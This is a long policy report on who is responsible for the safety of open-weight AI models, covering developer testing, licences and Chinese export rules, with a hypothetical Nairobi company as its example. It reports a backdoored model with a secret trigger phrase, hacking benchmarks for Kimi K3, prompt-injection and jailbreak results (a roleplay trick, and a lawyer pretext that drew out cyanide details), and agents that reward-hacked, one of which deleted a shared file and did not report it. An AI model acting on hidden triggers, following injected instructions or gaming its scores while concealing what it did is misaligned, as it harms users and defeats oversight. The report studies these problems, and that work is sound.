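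Testing a fine-tuned model may not reveal harmful behaviour that a dishonest fine-tuner has hidden in it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that behaved well unless a secret phrase appeared in the request. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the phrase. The Nairobi company may have taken its base file from a volunteer it has never met, and its own tests would be unlikely to find such a phrase.

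The developer cannot test derivatives that do not exist yet, but it can find out how dangerous they could become. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and her co-authors object that OpenAI set the standards for this comparison itself, without outside oversight, and that the baseline changes whenever a more capable model appears. The test also does not show whether the hospital's own assistant, after its own training, still refuses the requests it should refuse and answers those it should answer.

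## What does the original developer owe after publishing the weights?

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, a test that nobody outside the company could have run in time. People disagree about whether every developer should have to do the same, and about what else a developer should be accountable for once others have copied its model. For now, much depends on which tests the developer chooses to run, which results it publishes and which licence it attaches.

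### Why the duty might fall on the developer

The case for developer responsibility starts from the fact that a release can't be undone. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely. Testing after publication lets a developer warn people who have already downloaded a model, but not take back their copies.

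The developer also knows things about a model that outsiders cannot learn from its weights. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of training its newest one on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the accusation and describes some test results as consistent with it. Anyone can now download that Kimi model, but the accusation remains hard to settle because Moonshot has the training data. An outsider who wants to know whether a model was trained on material about nerve agents has the same problem.

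One developer can also test on behalf of many adapters. If Alibaba does not check whether Qwen can help someone break into a hospital's computers, the five people in Nairobi won't either, because they have no security specialists and no reason to think of it while building an assistant for patients.

Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on a risk assessment, with developers holding back or restricting a model when there is a credible threat of misuse. They say the main weakness of leaving this to each company is the lack of a common standard, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

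### Why heavy duties might backfire

Alibaba cannot foresee that someone will adapt its model into a Swahili hospital assistant, let alone test the result. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, counts OpenAI's loss of control over gpt-oss after release as a drawback of openness. That loss of control is also a reason not to hold a developer to duties it can no longer perform, such as recalling a model.

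Openness can also help with safety. The agenda of a 2024 meeting hosted by Columbia University and Mozilla argued that open weights and tools let more people scrutinise a model. Weedon, one of the 45 researchers, engineers and policy people who took part, thinks the existing tools still fall well short of that. Open-weight models have had at least one practical use in safety, though, when Hugging Face used them to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to The Decoder. That same month, more than 50 companies signed a letter calling open-weight models essential to American leadership in AI, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports. That argument is about national advantage, so it carries little weight in Nairobi.

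Heavy duties might also lead developers to stop releasing weights. They already have a commercial reason to stop, since other companies earn money by running the models they publish. Interconnected, a technology blog, notes that Alibaba has tried keeping the most advanced version of Qwen on its own cloud. A developer that also faced lawsuits over every derivative might decide to keep all its models on its own servers. The Nairobi hospital would then have to send its patients' questions to a foreign server or stop using the model.

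These objections are strong against making developers liable for whatever others build, but much weaker against requiring them to test, since a developer can run a test like OpenAI's without foreseeing any particular adaptation.

The harder dispute is over what should happen when the test result is bad. A developer can reply that an equally capable model is already available, so withholding its own would protect nobody. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss, and others now make it with Chinese models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to reconstruct laboratory protocols on paper. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person produced about 85% of the Kimi group's total. The report treats the difference as evidence that Beam is slightly safer,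 though these scores are too skewed to show much about either model.

### Kimi K3, from announcement to download

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. For those 11 days K3 was in effect a closed model, and outsiders could test it while Moonshot could still decide not to publish the weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, did so. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

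They ran two tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The second, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance through stealing passwords to copying out the data, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder gives the exact ExploitBench percentages.

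| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 surpassed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks as of June, but stayed well behind the best closed models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. The systems of many clinics and local governments would fit that description.

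The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. This matters as much as the scores for anyone downloading the model, because a criminal could use K3 for this kind of work without first removing its refusals.

The agencies wanted to measure the most each model could do, so they switched off the filters that surround the closed American models on their makers' servers. Customers get those models with the filters on. The table therefore compares capability and does not show how much help an attacker could get from each product in practice. K3 might well be more useful to a criminal than the American models with their filters on, but the agencies did not test this.

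The agencies called the results preliminary and ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. TechInformed, a trade news site, sensibly concludes that the completed attempt does not show how reliably K3 could attack real corporate networks. The tests may also understate the risk, since the agencies report no test of a version of K3 fine-tuned for hacking. UK AISI had said that it would run its usual, broader cyber tests on K3 once the weights were public.

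Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as promised. The assessment contains no recommendation on whether it should publish them, and a developer in Beijing has no duty to wait for British or American testers. Washington also could not have controlled copies of K3 with a directive like the one it sent Anthropic over Fable 5 in June.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so the Nairobi company could not afford a machine that can run it. Such a company would use K3 through a host. Seven hosts were already offering it on OpenRouter by release day, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models.

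Three months later, Moonshot took a different approach to cyber risk. When it introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company had verified these scores, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed the previous model. Even so, Moonshot made the change before release, when it could still affect every copy, and measured its effect. The drop of less than ten points suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from its general coding skill, which Moonshot kept.

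### How other open models compare

Outside testers have examined several other open models, but mostly for ability rather than safety. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, alongside OpenAI's gpt-oss on two sets of hacking tasks. The Kimi model solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench and gpt-oss solved 42.2%, while on Cybench gpt-oss led by 49.5% to 40.0%. Neither result shows whether the models would refuse to help a criminal with hacking.

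CAISI also measured censorship by asking questions in four languages and counting how often the answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Such censorship does follow from where a model was made, and it fits the Ugandan report of pro-Beijing answers. The results also varied widely with the language of the question, and CAISI did not test Swahili or Luganda.

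A separate UK AISI study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had in February. On long simulated attacks the gap was nearer seven months, though AISI treats that as weaker evidence because there were fewer scenarios. Once a closed model shows a new ability to attack, a small African bank has perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download a similar model, with no filter and no account that its maker could close.

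On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. It covers 17 tests, including 12 new ones that Gray Swan introduced with the chipmaker Nvidia. Several of the tests concern agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions in other software with little supervision. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, told African readers in his headline that open models had fared worst, which is true for one of the two published sets of figures.

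The figures that support him come from attacks in which someone slips instructions into a prompt to change how the system behaves. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, lists the highest success rates for attackers as 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro, both open-weight models. Attacks on Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 2.3% of the time. The open model with the worst result came from Nvidia, an American company that had helped to design the tests.

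The other figures measure reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Two closed models did worst in these tests, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, compared with 0.8% for the best OpenAI model.

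How much this matters to the Nairobi company depends on what it builds. An assistant that only answers questions has little opportunity to cheat. If it also reads emails and books appointments, an attacker could hide an instruction in an email, and a base model that obeys such instructions two times out of three would be a poor choice. TechInformed cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, before connecting such an agent to real data, an organisation should decide who monitors it and who can stop it.

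Across these studies, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its safety at release. Testers have found Chinese models that help with hacking when asked, and the FT's reporters got a Llama model stripped of its safeguards to discuss poisons within minutes. No outside body has run the same refusal test on a broad range of Chinese and Western open models, so a general ranking would be guesswork.

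### What developers disclose about their own tests

A buyer in Lagos who wants to know how a developer tested a model usually has only what the developer chose to publish. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its technical documentation mentioned no safety tests before release. The publication Transformer, which pointed this out, said DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them and that the model was probably too weak to be truly dangerous. It still called skipping such tests extremely irresponsible, because a developer that does not test cannot know when its models become dangerous.

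Western developers also have gaps in what they publish about safety. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which does not commit the company to do so. The French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities.

Other developers publish more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models, describes 88 safety tasks with more than 16,000 scored answers for each model, and 311 more tasks for agents. The developers ran Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash through the same tests for comparison. They also tested every size of their own model, down to one with 0.9 billion weights, which is useful because most people download small models. But the 88 tasks are all in English, another model graded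 the answers, and the developer evaluated its own models.

Moonshot also tests its models, judging by its response to Mindgard, a security company. Mindgard told the BBC that in July 2026 it had found a way to talk Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm past their safeguards, after which they would discuss any subject. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day the K3 weights came out, and again about a week later. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September and says Moonshot made contact only well after that, once the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice*, a Romanian report of the BBC story. Moonshot replied that it values outside contributions and that its models had refused most such requests in internal tests. Mindgard did not show that the answers would work in practice.

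Answering emails that report faults is one of the few safety duties a developer can still perform after release. The developer can confirm a fault and warn the people who build on the model. A public page of known faults would help a fine-tuner in Nairobi more than most of the promises developers make.

Some developers have made formal safety promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Google and Meta. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, which include testing models for severe threats and being open about the models' limits. No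 court can enforce either document. A year after signing the second, DeepSeek released V3.2 with no safety tests in its documentation.

Moonshot made a narrower promise in its statement about K3.1 Pro, saying that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so an open model could be much more dangerous than any earlier open model without breaking the promise, and the release of K3 itself probably would not have broken it.

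### What the licences say

The licence is the only agreement between a developer and the people who download its model, and most licences are about copyright and credit. In an opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Seth Hays notes that the MIT licence, written in the 1980s for ordinary software, is 166 words long. It lets anyone do almost anything with the work if they keep the copyright notice, and it disclaims warranty and liability.

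Apache 2.0, the licence for the Qwen3 models and gpt-oss, has clearer terms on intellectual property and requires people to mark the files they have changed. It too disclaims warranties and liability, except where the law requires otherwise. Under the licence, a company that passes the model on may offer its customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and it must protect the original contributors against any resulting claims. So if the Nairobi company promises the hospital that the assistant is reliable, it alone is responsible for that promise.

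These disclaimers bind whoever accepts the licence. A patient who gets the wrong dose has not accepted it, so it may not stop her from suing Alibaba, but she would need another legal basis for a claim and a court with jurisdiction over a company in Hangzhou.

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) restrict how a model may be used. According to Hays, they usually list about 13 provisions in an annex, including bans on unlawful activity, harm, discrimination, defamation and disinformation. Chinese developers have changed the list. Hays reports that DeepSeek V3's licence omits the usual restriction on using the model in justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum decisions, and that Tencent added a ban on uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". He reads DeepSeek's omission as a sign of sympathy with Chinese surveillance, but a missing clause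 can't prove that, and the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences lack the restriction too without being read that way. His concern about Tencent's clause is better supported, because its wording closely follows a Chinese regulation and could cover answers about Taiwan or the Cultural Revolution.

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 is mostly about money. A company that sells access to the model as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. A small cloud business owned by a large African telecoms group could therefore need an agreement. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither rule would apply to the Nairobi company, because the licence exempts products that merely have the model built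 in and anything that runs through Moonshot's certified partners.

Willison notes that the separate agreement is new, as Moonshot's 2025 K2 licence had only the naming rule. Interconnected expects nearly every cloud company that resells models to exceed the threshold and reads the rule as a way for Moonshot to share in their revenue. The agreement could also matter for safety, because Moonshot will know which large hosts run K3 and could make filters or reports of abuse a condition of the contract. The public licence mentions neither. Interconnected argues that a contract also gives governments something to act on. American officials may lack the power to stop a company from downloading a file, but they have clearer powers over a business deal with a Chinese firm.

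MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has a naming rule that might help regulators more. Anyone who uses its model to make another one and distributes the result must put "MiniMax" at the start of the new model's name. The counts of derivatives described earlier depend on uploaders choosing to name the base model. A rule like MiniMax's, if people obeyed it, would let a hospital or a ministry see which developer's model the new one was based on.

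Developers rarely have the means to enforce restrictions on use. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. It is unclear whether an African court would enforce such a restriction. The developer would normally have to bring the case, because a licence gives no rights to people harmed by a forbidden use. It would first have to discover a breach that took place on a private server. Then it would have to convince the judge either that local copyright law protects weights calculated by a machine or that downloading a file created a contract. Hays says that disputes over the Chinese licences he examined would go to Chinese courts. A developer that won there would still need a Kenyan court to recognise the judgment before it could collect anything from a Kenyan firm. Suing five people in Nairobi would cost more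 than the developer could recover, so it would need another reason to sue.

K3's licence does not specify a court or governing law, and its only rule about conduct is that users must comply with applicable laws and regulations. In Kenya, that rule prohibits only what Kenyan law already prohibits.

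## What does China require of models its companies publish abroad?

Moonshot, like every developer in China, has to obey Chinese law, which has included detailed rules for chatbots since 2023. But those rules protect the public in China. None of the main Chinese rules in force in October 2026 required a company to show that a model was safe for users abroad before publishing its weights. Officials and scholars have proposed further requirements, with varying legal force.

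| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Effect on weights used in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Law | None, unless someone also offers the model to the public in China |
| Basic Safety Requirements, 2024 and 2025 | Standard | Indirect: companies train models to meet it |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Guidance | Advice to developers |
| Registration before technology exports, 16 October 2026 | Law, temporary | The developer may have to register a new release |
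| Adding 23 AI technologies to the export-control list, 16 October 2026 | Draft | Would require a licence for the most advanced models, automatic for open releases |
| Rules on releasing and reusing open models | Standard, still being drafted | Not yet known |
| Three-tier control of open models, May 2026 | Opinion | None |

### Where the 2023 rules stop

The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 2 limits it to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public within China, and excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The company's nationality makes no difference, so a foreign company with a chatbot in Shanghai has to comply, as Ito and Takaguchi point out in *Exporting Ideologies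 via AI?* (2025), while a Chinese company that offers one only in Kampala does not. On this wording, the Interim Measures do not apply to Alibaba when it uploads a Qwen model for foreign developers, or to the Nairobi hospital that uses it.

The duties inside China are heavy. Under Article 4, a service must uphold "socialist core values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. It also bans obscenity, ethnic hatred and false and harmful information. Before a model goes public, its company must file it with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the company submits its test questions, an explanation of how it checked its training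 data, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model cut an answer short. CAC staff reportedly test the model as well.

The pass marks come from the Basic Safety Requirements, which a national standards committee published in February 2024. At least 90% of a model's answers in a general content test must be acceptable. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95% of political and discriminatory questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

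A hospital can learn little from these tests. In August 2024 a state standards institute and Fudan University published 2,100 practice questions. Ito and Takaguchi count 700 under violations of socialist core values, a category that also includes terrorism and pornography, and 60 under harm to people's physical or mental health. Colville and colleagues found no question in a set of samples that tested whether a model would give out information that could help someone commit suicide. The only question on biological weapons asked how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. Colville and colleagues add that companies almost certainly run their own safety tests but do not publish them.

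Another Chinese rule would suit the hospital better. Since July 2026, platforms in China that host popular chatbots with a human-like persona have had to submit security assessments, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Chinese media reported that the rule bars these chatbots from posing as doctors and giving serious advice without credentials. Platforms submit the assessments to their local CAC office, and there is no CAC office in Nairobi.

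The Chinese rules still affect the file the Nairobi company downloads, because a developer that trains a model to pass the CAC's tests often publishes the same model abroad. The protection may be weaker abroad. Colville and colleagues got a small Qwen2.5 model to explain how to make explosives with simple tricks in English, none of which worked in Chinese. The newer Qwen3 resisted many of the tricks, but anyone can still download the older model, which remains popular with fine-tuners.

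The CAC published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in Chinese and English in 2025. The framework lists risks and suggests safeguards for companies. According to an expert opinion issued with it, one aim is to win international trust so that Chinese AI can expand globally. Colville and colleagues call it the first Chinese government document to mention "catastrophic risks" prominently, although it does not define them. They also found that the Chinese version includes a warning about a threat to "ideological security" that the English version leaves out. They say the CAC has acknowledged the safety risks of open models but proposed no substantive change beyond governance at home.

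### From a court roundtable to an export list

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Gu Lingyun, a Beijing academic, raised the problem that nobody can recall published weights or see where they go. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe the discussion. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control:

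- Developers of basic and general-purpose open models would only file them with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Companies would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of a chemical or biological weapon, or whose published parameters could help find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second criterion might already rule out K3, given its results in the British and American hacking tests. Chen's and Huang's proposals are opinions, and a court's hosting a discussion of them does not mean it has adopted them. But by late July a commentary account run by the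 state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the tiered approach to a general audience.

Cheung and Wang, citing Reuters, report that by early July the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At those meetings, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

A formal measure followed on 16 October, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). One part, which took effect immediately, requires companies to register before they export any of 40 listed technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporting includes selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner. Companies must state who will receive it, in which country,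 for what use and at what expected price. The requirement lasts until a revised export catalogue takes effect.

That revised catalogue is the draft part, and MOFCOM invited comments on it until 15 November. It would ban some exports and require a licence for others. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a language model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

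- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit of training compute, to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached that level by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion weights. Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. This condition matters more in China, where developers short of computing power often build very large models that use only a fraction of their weights for each task.
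- It ranks among the world's top ten, on public evaluations, for overall performance or on a narrower measure such as usage, training efficiency or safety.

The third condition is the loosest because the draft does not name a ranking body. A model could even need a licence because it scored unusually well on safety. Press reports also differ on the draft's scope. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, treats such data as a separate ground for control, which is closer to ChinaTalk's account.

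China's proposed export controls on AI would make open release easier than other exports. The Ministry of Commerce explained the rules in answers to journalists, reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A company that wants to publish a restricted model would get an automatic licence, so it could in effect export as soon as it had filed. Technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API would not.

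The draft would therefore change little for the Nairobi company, whose Qwen model is already public and has a few billion weights, far below the two-trillion mark. A telecoms group that wanted Alibaba to install its largest unpublished model in Lagos might need to wait for a licence. The draft thus includes only part of Chen's second tier, with licensing for frontier models but no security assessment for models published openly.

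The ministry gives safety as one reason for the controls. Its spokesperson said that malicious groups could use some of the listed technology to attack infrastructure, and that managing it would keep AI under human control. The draft would ban the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and would restrict the export of AI that helps find software flaws. It is hard to predict how officials would apply these rules to a general model that can also write attack code. ChinaTalk lists the controls on frontier models among those that seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property. On that reading, officials would check whether valuable Chinese technology is leaving the country, which would not help users abroad, such as a patient in Nairobi.

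DeepSeek and MiniMax quickly registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. The CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian announced the registrations on 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account said that AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans as usual, Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. DeepSeek had no model above two trillion weights at the time, so it may have registered because of a ranking, a coming release or caution. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

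The main new risk for African developers is to the supply of future models. In the opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the models now but is making clear that it can. Once officials license each new frontier model, they can switch from automatic to slow approval without a new law. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to rush out large models before the draft becomes final.

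Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how open models are released and reused. This draft has had less attention than others, but it could come closest to addressing the Nairobi company's problem. A good standard could require or encourage Alibaba to publish its safety results and known faults with every model, where fine-tuners in any country could read them. A standard concerned mainly with compliance inside China would do less for anyone abroad. Neither kind of standard could bind a Kenyan company.

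### Two readings of Xi's speech

Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3. He said, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, took this as an endorsement of open models. Two days later Alibaba announced that it would publish Qwen 3.8, after keeping the previous version closed.

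The same speech also supports a more cautious reading. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that openness was the first of four views Xi offered on AI, and that in the second he asked countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, so "controllability" covers the party's political control as well as the control of dangerous machines.

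Alex Colville, who writes the ASPI newsletter and co-wrote *Guided Intelligence*, traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 plan for AI, which predates today's language models. It meant sharing research and technology in general, and state media still used it that way in March 2026, about chip designs. He thinks the slogan is so vague that Beijing could withdraw frontier models without abandoning it.

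Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The October draft supports his view, since it would grant automatic licences for open release but ban the export of some attack technology. He does not expect fear of dissidents to end open release, because the state already watches China's internet closely. He thinks a cyber attack or a pathogen made with a model's help is more likely to do so. If people blamed a Chinese model for a disaster, he adds, China's reputation could suffer as it did over Covid.

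That worry about reputation is perhaps Beijing's strongest incentive to care about harm abroad, but it applies only to harm that draws wide attention. A wrong dose given in a Nairobi hospital would not trouble anyone in Beijing. Webster is also sure that the government could stop a company from releasing weights, so officials evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. They did not publish their reasons, and foreign users have no way to request them.

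### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. The UN secretary-general attended. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance development, except that WAICO mainly offers access to models.

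According to the party newspaper People's Daily, as cited by ASPI, the organisation is meant to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, create an open-source ecosystem and share good governance practices. Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries in his speech. He also promised AI application centres run jointly with regional bodies, including the African Union and the Arab League. The Commerce Ministry said in October that technology exports needed for cooperation among WAICO members would get extra help, so membership may become a practical advantage if licensing tightens.

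Neither ASPI nor Cheung and Wang mention any duty for member states or their companies to test a model before sharing it, report faults or pay for harm. The closest thing they mention is sharing good practice. The founding agreement may contain more detail, but an African health ministry that joined because of these promises would have no reason to think WAICO would help it if an adapted model went wrong.

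During the conference, China's industry ministry issued a plan for a global "ethical" framework, and the CAC proposed one covering AI agents throughout their lifecycle. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the planning ministry also linked open-source sharing to compliance systems. These plans and proposals give foreign users no rights.

Some African governments had already accepted part of China's approach. At a China-Africa summit in September 2024, Chinese officials and African Union leaders agreed on a plan that included help with AI. According to Colville and colleagues, the African side agreed in return to adhere to China's vision of AI security, set out in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. That vision stresses that states should not interfere in each other's affairs, which leaves each government to deal with the models its own people use.

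### Do Chinese rules travel with the weights?

In a June 2026 article, Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, and Xu Lei argue that China can spread its rules without formal agreements. They expect countries offered high-performance open models as a public good to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this "using technology to carry rules" and consider it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Cheung and Wang, who translate the passage, present it as unusually frank about the conditions attached to the models.

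Most of China's rules cannot be passed on through a model's weights. Downloading Qwen does not give a Kenyan developer a regulator, a filing duty or a complaints office. The weights can carry trained behaviour, including what the model refuses to discuss and whose version of events it gives. Zhang's argument therefore depends partly on whether that behaviour persists when someone abroad retrains the model.

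Ito and Takaguchi tested this with Japanese models. They took 300 of the 2,100 Chinese practice questions, on subjects such as subversion, national security and separatism, and posed them in Chinese to 25 models. They counted how often the answers contained refusals or hedging phrases, such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model".

| Group | Models tested | Answers that refused or hedged |
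|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% |
| Western (Meta's Llama) | 4 | 5.8% |

The Japanese models varied widely around their average. Two never refused or hedged, one did so on 11% of questions, and one did so on 35.7%, close to the average for the Chinese models. All four had received further training on Japanese text, so that alone does not explain the difference, and Ito and Takaguchi could not say what does. Of the two models that still refused or hedged, one called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and the other condemned the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent.

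The figures may understate political influence, because a model that recites Beijing's position without hedging counts as having answered. They may also overstate it, because several questions ask how to spread false information or inflame people, and a Western model might refuse those too. The larger Llama 2 refused or hedged on 21.3% of the questions, a higher share than three of the four Japanese models. The researchers asked every question in Chinese, while a customer in Osaka would use Japanese.

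Colville and colleagues looked at fewer answers in more detail, usually asking each question three times. One assistant they tested was NurAI, launched in August 2025 for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. Zetrix, a Malaysian company that runs government services online, built it on DeepSeek's V3 model, with technical help from DeepSeek. Asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When the researchers mistyped "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. In Malay, it treated a question about supporting Taiwan's democracy as conflicting with an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle.

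The apostrophe is good evidence that the limits survived the new training and that a small change in the question could bring them out. This fits the earlier finding that a model keeps its underlying knowledge after refusal training, although here the later training came from Zetrix and the earlier training from DeepSeek. Other answers are harder to attribute. When the researchers asked in Malay and Indonesian about China's human rights record, NurAI showed only two Indonesian newspapers as sources, both of which have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media. That slant may have come from the local material and not from DeepSeek.

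NurAI's other safeguards had also changed. It resisted a trick that worked on DeepSeek, in which the user asks the model to play a dead grandmother who tells bedtime stories about making drugs or explosives. But it gave full details on making cyanide to a user who posed as a lawyer preparing a murder case, a request that Kimi K2 Thinking, ChatGPT and Claude refused. Zetrix built the assistant for legal and government experts, which may explain why it answered.

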